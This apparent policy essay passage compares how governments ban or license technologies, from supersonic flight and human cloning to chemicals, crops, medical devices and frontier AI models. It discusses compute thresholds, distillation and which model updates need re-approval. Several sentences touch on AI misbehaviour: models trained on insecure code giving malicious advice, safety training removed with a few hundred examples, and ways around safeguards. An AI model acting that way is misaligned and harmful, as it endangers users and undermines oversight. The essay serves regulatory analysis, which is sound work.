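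The technical case for lifting the ban depends on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends shock waves upward. If an aircraft flies high enough and only a little faster than sound, the boom turns back before it reaches the surface. NASA measured this effect in flight tests in 2012. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025 under one of the FAA's test permits.

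On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The agency announced a proposal on June 30, 2026, almost seven months after that deadline, that would in effect replace the ban with a license. Operators would be allowed to fly supersonically over land if the pressure from any boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. An operator would have to show the FAA how it would stay within the limit and follow any conditions the agency set, but would not need permission for each flight.

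The ban still applied while the FAA took public comments, which were due by August 17, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. Passenger flights need further rules. The FAA does not expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of a new supersonic airliner until the agency has also set noise limits for takeoff and landing. The president's order gives the FAA until June 6, 2027, to issue final noise standards. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress was considering its own supersonic bill in the summer of 2026.

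The 1973 rule was clear, but it banned quiet supersonic flights along with loud ones. The new limit is closer to the harm, but it is strict enough that some low-boom flights would exceed it. NASA is testing one low-boom aircraft, the X-59, whose shape is meant to soften the boom. The FAA wants more research before it allows commercial low-boom flights above the limit.

NASA had its measurements for more than a decade before a president ordered the repeal, so evidence alone did not reopen the question. But without the test permits, the manufacturer could not have demonstrated the technique over the United States.

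### Cloning, gene editing and mitochondrial donation

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol banning the cloning of human beings. Many countries have since banned it in their own laws, although the United States has no federal statute against it.

The British government thought its 1990 law on fertility treatment already covered cloning. In November 2001 a court ruled that it didn't, because the law defined an embryo by reference to fertilization, and cloning makes an embryo without it. Parliament took less than three weeks to pass a new law making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilization. Britain's highest court later ruled that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos.

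This line was easy to draw because it depended on a single physical act, implanting a cloned embryo. Scientists could still apply for a license to create cloned embryos for research. Hardly anyone was asking for a cloned child, and people who could not conceive had alternatives such as in vitro fertilization (IVF), donated eggs or sperm, and adoption. The risk was also plain, since Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos. Better results in animals would weaken the safety argument, but many people would still object to deliberately copying a person.

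Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that the child can pass on. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none that explicitly allowed it.

The United States has an unusual ban on trials involving heritable changes to embryos. Since 2015, Congress has included a clause in the annual budget that stops the FDA from acknowledging applications for such trials. Without the clause, the FDA would have to review these applications and could approve them. The clause does not make the procedure itself a crime.

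Demand for heritable editing is stronger than demand for cloning because some couples carry genes for serious diseases. But most of these couples can avoid passing on the disease by using IVF, where a clinic creates several embryos, tests them, and implants one that has not inherited it. Editing would mainly help the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo. More accurate editing would strengthen the case for letting them use it, but would not settle whether parents should alter the DNA of descendants who cannot consent, or how a government would stop clinics from offering to make children taller.

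Britain has licensed one heritable genetic change. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. In the technique Britain uses, a clinic fertilizes one of the mother's eggs and a donor's egg, then replaces the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child inherits healthy mitochondria from the donor and almost all of its other genes from its parents.

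In 2008 Parliament amended the law to keep a general ban on implanting altered embryos but let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease. It approved the exception in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons. A clinic needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which must also approve each patient. The authority licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births to seven women. The babies had either no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA or levels well below those that usually cause disease, but doctors must follow the children for years to know how well the treatment worked.

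Britain could draw an unusually clear line between what it allowed and what it banned. Mitochondria have 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus, and the regulations do not allow clinics to alter nuclear DNA. Some of the women also had no good alternative. Embryo testing does not work if all of a woman's eggs carry high levels of faulty mitochondria, and using a donor's egg gives her a child who is not genetically hers. Britain had an experienced regulator that already licensed every fertility clinic, so it could allow a few treatments without opening a general market. In the United States, the budget clause also covers mitochondrial donation, so the FDA cannot consider the same evidence.

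### Whether anyone really wanted the technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which people gave up something valuable, because restraint is easy when nobody wants the product. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

One form of geoengineering is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and slow global warming. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it at scale, mainly because climate scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments. They object partly because nobody has shown it to be safe, which is difficult to do without experiments.

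Italy banned nuclear power outright, while the United States kept a licensing system but made plants so expensive to build that almost nobody applied. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no American nuclear plant both started construction after 1978 and finished before 2023. A licensing system can therefore stop most of an industry without a legislature voting for a ban.

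The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' table of cases, estimates that forgoing these trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. That figure depends on how quickly manufacturers could have supplied the extra doses.

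AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Companies obey partly because breaking the rules would disgrace them. Small scientific communities also have a lot of influence early on. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators are also cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful.

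The main objection is that decision-makers may not have been tempted to use these technologies. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A cooler climate would be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge the world for it. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved lives, but it would not have collected most of the value of those lives. The objection is weaker for nuclear power, because utilities had bought plants and sold the electricity, and France kept building plants after other countries had stopped.

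In the Verfassungsblog essay on technologies that governments and companies held back, Matthijs Maas considers a similar objection, that states abandon a weapon only when they realize it will not work. He accepts that this explains some cases, but points out that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered, although the bomb clearly works. Treaties, public pressure and fear of the risks contributed to restraint elsewhere. Historians can also exaggerate how unattractive a technology was, because it is easy to assume that an abandoned project would have failed anyway.

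Maas's reply shows that governments can give up technologies that work, but not that they can do so however strong the demand. Suppliers to two armies backed blinding lasers, but airlines were already losing interest in supersonic flight, and cloning had almost no customers. None of these bans had to stop an industry already making large profits.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

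Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

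#### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system would stay under human control. The FAA now has a proposed limit for acceptable flights, 0.11 pounds per square foot, but there is no comparable number for AI. A licensing authority would have to refuse every application or approve one without adequate proof. It would also face enormous pressure from companies that had already spent billions on a model, whereas a ban would discourage them from spending the money in the first place.

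Supporters of a ban also argue that Congress could repeal an unnecessary ban but could not undo a catastrophe. AI Impacts adds that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controlling AI as well as the world has controlled nuclear power might not be enough.

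This argument depends on what researchers learn during the ban. Suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Many people would accept a ten-year delay for that. But if researchers learned nothing in that time, the chance would still be 10%, and the ban would only have postponed both the risk and the benefits. If the ban also stopped safety experiments, the lack of evidence could keep it in place, as with the opposition to geoengineering research. Test permits like those for supersonic flight might avoid this problem, but testing a superintelligent system could itself be dangerous, so researchers would have to work on weaker models and hope that the results carried over.

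#### Where to draw the line

The blinding laser protocol defined the weapons it banned by what they were designed to do, but developers design general AI models to do almost anything. The cloning ban applied to a single physical act that comes well before the harm. Training a model is also an act, but the developer may not know until training has finished whether the model is superintelligent.

This is presumably why the Sanders and Casar bill includes precursor traits. A list of early signs lets the government act before superintelligence exists. But if the list is too broad, it will cover useful systems already on sale, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but like the Mach 1 rule, it would ban some harmless activity. It could also miss a dangerous model that needed less compute than expected.

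A ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or to an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is generally skeptical of new AI regulation, but this is a fair question for supporters too. If the ban covers all such work, it would stop much of what AI companies do every day. If it covers only systems that improve themselves without human help, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

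#### Demand and lost benefits

Demand for frontier AI is much stronger than it was for any of the banned technologies above. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each improved model, and the revenue helps pay for the next one. AI Impacts expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could.

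Many supporters of a ban say that specialized systems and today's general models could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines, without the risk. If they are right, a ban would sacrifice relatively little. But if some diseases can be cured only with the help of a superintelligent system, people will die waiting for it, and those deaths are also irreversible.

Some opponents think that going without advanced AI would do even more harm. The writer Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance of death or serious decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, replies that problems such as engineered diseases and economic stagnation are serious but that the chance of disaster is nowhere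 near 50%, and that more powerful AI could make engineered diseases a bigger danger. Neither side has a reliable way to calculate these probabilities, so the comparison depends heavily on how a person already sees the future.

#### Rivals abroad

A ban in one country might let developers elsewhere take the lead. The laser protocol avoided this problem because the United States and China, the two countries with weapons close to sale, both supported it. But it did so by leaving out production, which would have required inspections. A treaty on superintelligence would have to cover development, because that is what it would need to prevent. A country might sign such a treaty and break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it continued its biological weapons program after signing a treaty against it.

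The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett argue that a permanent ban would need something like a global government or police state. AI Impacts thinks ordinary regulation could be enough to maintain a ban for several decades. Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier models need, or the equipment used to make those chips. Industries that regulation has destroyed in one country also don't usually reappear elsewhere, because clusters of skilled people and investors are hard to rebuild.

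These are good reasons to think that a ban could slow the work, but weaker reasons to expect it to last. Most of AI Impacts' examples of worldwide restraint cover about 50 years, and the group admits that AI is easier to develop remotely and to copy than most technologies. It also argued in 2023 that governments could not yet distinguish the promises of AI companies from ordinary hype. That is much less true now, so a government that agreed to a ban, or was tempted to cheat on one, would have a clearer idea of what it was giving up.

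Licensing particular steps would require less agreement about where superintelligence begins. Lorica sees more promise in requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. A government could refuse permission for that step until someone produced convincing evidence. This might amount to a ban for the most capable models, but the rest of the industry could still operate, and developers would have a reason to work on producing the evidence.

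## Defining what needs approval, and when a changed product needs it again

A government that licenses a technology has to define which products need a license. The test it uses, or trigger, limits what the rest of the system can achieve, because the authority never examines products that fall outside it. But if the trigger is too broad, officials spend their time on harmless products.

Under existing laws, whether a product needs approval depends on what it is for, whether it is new, how it was made, or how closely it resembles something already on sale. All of these tests have gaps, often because people began making or using the product differently after the law passed.

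### What the product is for

American law defines drugs mainly by intended use. If a company sells a substance to treat or prevent a disease, the substance is generally a drug and needs approval. In 2009 the FDA warned General Mills that it was selling Cheerios as an unapproved drug, because the company claimed on the box that the cereal could lower cholesterol by 4% in six weeks. General Mills could sell the same cereal without the FDA's permission if it dropped the claim.

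Intended use also affects how much evidence the FDA wants for a medical device. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, and those in class III, the riskiest, usually need an approval much like a drug's. In *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Development and Innovation*, David Feigal, a former head of the FDA's device center, gives the example of a laboratory test for breast cancer patients. The test is in class II if doctors use it to predict how the disease will develop, and records from past patients may be enough evidence. But the same test is in class III, and would probably need a new clinical trial, if doctors will rely on it alone to choose a treatment.

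This lets a regulator demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. But a company controls only what it claims, and buyers may use the product for something else. In 1987 surgeons began removing gallbladders through small incisions, using instruments made for gynecology. Feigal notes that by 1992 an expert conference had recommended this as the treatment of choice, although nobody had run a randomized trial. Patients liked the change, but surgeons could have adopted a worse procedure just as freely.

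An approval rule based on intended use would miss the uses of a frontier model that most worry governments. Such a model has no single intended use, and no developer would advertise one as an aid to making biological weapons. Intended use could still be a good trigger for narrower products, such as a medical app that runs on a frontier model.

### Whether the product is new

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made American companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they manufactured a new chemical, but did not require them to provide any minimum safety data. If the agency took no action within 90 days, production could begin, as the campaign group Toxic-Free Future explains in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*.

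According to *TSCA 2.0* (Schmidt, 2016), the law in effect exempted about 62,000 chemicals already on sale. The EPA could demand tests on one of these only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, which it often could not do without the tests. In 1989 it tried to ban products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A court overturned the ban two years later because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options, such as warning labels. By 2011 the EPA had used the law to control nine of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use.

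New chemicals faced only a little more scrutiny. Companies submitted 40,151 notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders, which typically restrict a chemical or require tests, and companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when they expected it to act. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* says the agency formally judged the risk of only about one new chemical in five and let the rest go to market.

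Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical before manufacture begins, which turned a notification system into an approval system and increased the agency's workload about fivefold. By April 2025 it had completed 2,267 cases under the new law:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
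| Blocked, at least until the company supplied more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A court later threw out nine of the 23 orders blocking a chemical. The restrictions seem to matter much more than the refusals. Under the old law, most of these chemicals would have reached the market without any formal judgment of their risk.

Judging only new products strictly also protects old ones from competition. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *New Chemicals Program* (2025) that the EPA met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The EPA still had 571 submissions waiting on June 1, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). Six of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed said that the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the whole industry,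 but the claim is plausible, because a company that wants to replace a harmful solvent with a safer one has to wait for permission while its competitor can keep selling the harmful one.

The 2016 law also lets the EPA order tests on existing chemicals without first showing that they might be dangerous. But the exemption left a large backlog. The law requires the agency to keep at least 20 evaluations under way, and each can take three years, so the minimum pace is about seven a year. Schmidt reports an industry estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 chemicals in active use and an environmental group's estimate of 30,000 to 50,000. Even if only 1,000 chemicals needed a full evaluation, the EPA would take 150 years at that pace.

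A law on frontier models would have to deal with existing products too. If it exempted every model already on sale, a developer could keep selling an old model with weak safeguards while a better-protected one waited for approval. The problem should be smaller than with chemicals, because customers soon switch to newer models. But it could last much longer if developers were free to keep improving an exempt model.

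### How developers made it, or what it is like

In the United States, whether a genetically modified crop needs approval depends largely on how developers make it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has regulated these crops since 1987 under its powers over plant pests (organisms that damage plants). According to a USDA notice in the Federal Register (2026), a developer needs a permit, or in simpler cases must send a notification, if the plant, the source of its new genes or the organism that carried them in is a plant pest. The USDA can also regulate a plant if it has reason to believe that the plant is itself a pest.

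This covered most of the early crops, because developers usually inserted genes with a soil bacterium that causes tumors on plants. Newer methods don't need the bacterium. In April 2016 the USDA told Yinong Yang, a scientist at Pennsylvania State University, that it would not regulate a mushroom he had edited with CRISPR to resist browning, because the mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*. Developers had used the same loophole for about 30 other new crops in the previous five years, according to Quartz's *A loophole is letting genetically modified foods sidestep American GMO regulations*.

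The mushroom was probably harmless. But in 2011 the USDA had also declined to regulate a lawn grass that Scotts had made resistant to a common weedkiller, and that grass could more plausibly become a nuisance. In a KQED report, Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the system "not science-based, but trigger-based". He pointed out that it could also lead the USDA to regulate a harmless crop just because the crop contained a gene from a plant virus.

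The USDA tried to fix this in 2020 with a rule that focused on the plant's properties and exempted some changes that conventional breeding could produce. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024, partly because the department had not properly analyzed conflicting evidence about the exemption. At least 99 plants had already qualified, and they kept their status, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre 2020 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms*. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) confirms that the USDA has returned to the older rules. In May 2026 the department asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms, since decades of reviews had not shown that engineered ones carried different risks.

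The European Union has now made much the same change that the American court reversed. Under its older law, whether a crop needed approval also depended on how it was made. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops needed approval as genetically modified organisms, which could take years, even for a single precise edit. Crops bred by causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals were exempt because those techniques had a long safety record, even though the plants could have thousands of unknown changes.

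The new EU regulation, adopted on June 17, 2026, creates two categories of plants (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like any other plant. Plants with larger or more complex changes still need a risk assessment and approval. At Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

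A trigger based on a product's properties tracks the risk more closely, but it takes more work to apply. The old American test only required asking which organisms a developer had used. Under the new European test, someone has to examine the plant to decide whether it needs a full review.

### How closely it resembles an earlier product

Most medical devices that the FDA reviews before sale do not go through full approval. The maker uses a route called 510(k), after a section of the law, and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one with the same intended use. The earlier device, called the predicate, can be any device legally sold before 1976 or cleared through 510(k) since then. Feigal says there are about 3,500 of these applications a year and that only about one in ten relies on clinical testing.

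The FDA could not give all of these devices the scrutiny it gives drugs. It had to clear about 15 every working day and had at most about 20 days of staff time for each, whereas reviewing a new drug takes years of staff time. The lighter process also helps small companies and lets makers improve their products quickly.

Small differences add up. Suppose each new version of an implant has a metal part 10% thinner than the version before, and the FDA accepts each comparison. After seven versions the part is less than half as thick as the original, although no single change looked important. If the only clinical trial was on the original, nobody has tested anything like the current design in patients.

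DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip had this kind of history. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) without a clinical trial, based on a chain of predicates going back to hips from before 1976. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA has required full approval for metal-on-metal hips of this type since 2016.

Feigal describes two weaknesses. The FDA has little power to remove obsolete devices from the list of possible predicates, so a maker may be able to compare its product with a poor one. The maker also decides whether a later change needs a new 510(k), so the implant used in a hospital may no longer match the one in the FDA's records. But a device with no predicate goes into class III by default, which can put a harmless new device through the most demanding process.

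An AI developer could similarly argue that its new model is only slightly more capable than one already on the market. The FDA accepts such arguments largely because it has thousands of devices to review. A regulator of frontier models would review far fewer applications, so it would have less reason to accept a comparison in place of tests.

### When an approved product changes

Aviation authorities decide how much of a design to re-examine according to the size of the change. In the United States, a minor change is one with no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect safety. The manufacturer can make such a change under a procedure the FAA has accepted. For a major change, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the altered design is safe, and the FAA then amends the existing type certificate. If the FAA would have to investigate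 almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

An amended certificate lets the manufacturer reuse the evidence for everything that stays the same. It can be hard to decide whether the changed product must meet the original safety standards or the current ones, which may be stricter. The FAA generally requires a significant change to meet current standards, except for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little safety. A design can therefore stay in production for decades under one certificate, as the Boeing 737 has from the original 1967 model to the 737 MAX.

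A company that wants to make a major change to an aircraft another company designed, such as converting an airliner to carry cargo, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the change is safe and does not make the rest of the aircraft unsafe.

AI-enabled medical devices change much more often than aircraft. A maker may want to retrain its software every few months as it collects more data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it and passes the tests.

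Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would be a new intended use.

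Congress also dealt with the problem of small differences adding up. If a device changes under one of these plans, the predicate for another applicant's device can only be the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved.

### Counting training compute

The best-known trigger for extra duties on AI models is training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California's law on frontier developers sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires approval before release.

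For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers the developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

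A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

*6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The developer could get under the European threshold by training the same model on 8.3 trillion tokens, but that would usually make the model weaker. A model of this size would need more than 83 trillion tokens to pass the Californian threshold of 10^26.

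The European Commission (2025) also gives a way to estimate compute from the hardware, which a regulator could use to check the developer's figure. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training run should take about 52 days. A developer who reported much lower total compute would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

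Both estimates can be made before training starts. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring developers to get authorization before they begin training any model above a large compute threshold. A capability test cannot be used that early, because there is no model to test yet.

### What the compute count leaves out

A training-compute threshold depends on how a developer made a model, so it has the same basic weakness as the plant-pest trigger. When developers find other ways to make capable models, a fixed threshold no longer separates the risky models from the rest.

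Distillation is one such method. The developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher". Suppose the student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the European threshold. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated all the text, that took another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, since generating a token needs only the first two operations per parameter. Even when this is counted, as the AI Act intends, the total is less than a tenth of the threshold. The student usually won't match its teacher on every skill, but it may come close on those the developer chose to pass on.

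Reinforcement learning also complicates a compute threshold. After the initial training, the developer has the model attempt problems and rewards it for good answers. If a developer spent 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the initial training and 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the model would cross the European threshold of 10^25 only if the rule counted both. A good definition can solve this, as in California's law, which explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the model might then cross the threshold months after its release.

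The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example in January 2025 with R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply that training the underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

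More computation at the time of use is harder to include. A developer can let a model reason for hours instead of seconds, or run hundreds of copies and keep the best answer. This can make a model much more capable at difficult tasks without adding to its training compute.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the compute used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and it lists among the threshold's main challenges that it may fail to filter out safe models. At that rate, developers would go from 1.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about 15 months. A threshold that covered only the leading models when lawmakers chose it could soon cover dozens of ordinary ones. Better training methods could also produce models that match the earlier leaders' abilities but fall below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models,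 but it would also leave more of these capable models uncovered.

### Adding the size of the company

A law can spare small developers by adding a test of company size. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes to cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The spending threshold matters because a well-funded laboratory might spend billions before it sells anything.

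Revenue and spending are easy to check in a company's accounts, and large companies can better afford to comply. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending could train the 200-billion-parameter model and stay outside the rule. Anthropic also has an interest here, although its proposal would cover Anthropic itself.

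| Model | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, large company | Yes | No | Covered |
| The same model from the start-up | Yes | No | Not covered |
| 10-billion-parameter student, large company | No | No | Not covered |
| 500 billion parameters, 35 trillion tokens, large company | Yes | Yes | Covered |

Lawmakers could instead use company size alone and cover every model that a large developer makes, including distilled models and those it uses only internally. This would also cover many harmless models, so the authority would need a quick way to dismiss them.

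### Measuring what the model can do

A capability trigger would cover any model that passed a certain level on a test, for example by giving a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. It could apply to all four models in the table. It would also remain relevant if training methods changed, because it is based on a property of the product, as the new European crop rules are.

Developers would have to test a model to find out whether it needed approval. If they ran the tests themselves, those who wanted to avoid applying would have a reason to test badly. A model may also score higher with different instructions or tools, so a low score can mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

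Another possible standard is whether a model is as capable as the leading models, but this measures its rank rather than its danger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can treat a model below the compute line as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this leaves the Commission wide discretion, since the standard will change as models improve. An approval rule based on this standard could stop covering a model once better ones come out, even if the model can still help someone make a weapon.

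Compute and capability work better together than either does alone as tests for which models need approval. The authority can use a compute threshold to decide which developers must notify it before training and run a set of tests, then use the results to decide whether the model needs full approval. The AI Act already treats its compute threshold as a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The authority would also need the power to call in any model below the threshold that it had good reason to think dangerous, including a small one distilled from a model that had needed approval.

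### Which updates should need approval again

Developers often keep training a model after its release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the EU's guidelines do not count the result as a new model if the original developer does the training. That works for the AI Act because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. The same rule would leave a serious gap in an approval system, because a company could get approval for a weak early version and then train it into a much more capable one without applying again.

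By contrast, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens.

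That threshold protects small businesses that adapt a model for their customers, but it is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. Researchers have removed much of a model's safety training with a few hundred examples. Training the same model on 10 million tokens, far more than they needed, takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one 500,000th of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. The FAA, by contrast, bases its review for a supplemental type certificate on what the modification did to the aircraft, however little work it took.

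A developer can change a model in important ways without further training, for example by connecting it to the internet, letting it run code without supervision, or letting it work on a task for days instead of minutes. Aircraft certificates deal with this kind of change by stating limits, such as a maximum weight and speed. A model's license could likewise list the tools and amount of computation that the authority assumed when it approved the model, and the developer would need permission to go beyond them. Releasing the weights should need its own approval even if the model is unchanged, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

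Most updates matter less, and a predetermined change control plan could cover many of them. The authority might approve in advance any update that corrects errors, improves the model's Spanish or makes it refuse harmful requests more often, provided the model's scores on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests stay within agreed limits.

The limits should apply to the total change since the last full approval. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of hacking skill when the authority approves it, and a rise of more than five percentage points requires a new application. If each monthly update adds four points and the developer compares it only with the previous version, the model can reach 64% in six months without a new application. If the developer compares each update with the approved version, the second update would require one.

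Such plans are harder to write for a frontier model than for stroke software, because training on one task can change a model's behavior on others. In 2025 researchers led by Jan Betley found that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer would therefore have to repeat all its safety tests after any further training, even if the update had a narrow purpose.

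Urgent fixes need a different rule. If users find a way around a safeguard, the public is worse off while the developer waits for permission to repair it. It would be enough for the developer to make the repair, notify the authority within a day or so, and run the usual tests afterwards. For routine updates, the developer would have to make the first judgment about whether approval is needed, as device makers do under 510(k), since no authority could review every update in advance. To avoid the mismatch that Feigal describes, the developer could send the authority a record of each update and its test results, so that officials always know which version people are using.

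## Deciding what the applicant must show, and who tests it

Once a product needs approval, the authority must decide what evidence is enough and who will produce it. In both medicine and aviation, the applicant does most of the testing and officials check the work. A drug company has to show that its product did more good than harm in large trials, even if nobody fully understands how the drug works, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to explain why each dangerous failure is very unlikely.

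### Testing a new drug

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, mainly to learn which doses are poisonous. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for trials in people. The trials can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so this step is a notification rather than a license.

Human trials usually have three phases:

- Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months.
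- Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, and takes one to four years.

Few people take the drug while doctors know little about it. In a good phase 3 trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the drug, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got it. The company also has to say in advance which result will count as success. If it could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and pick the best one afterwards, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of passing at least one test at the usual 5% level.

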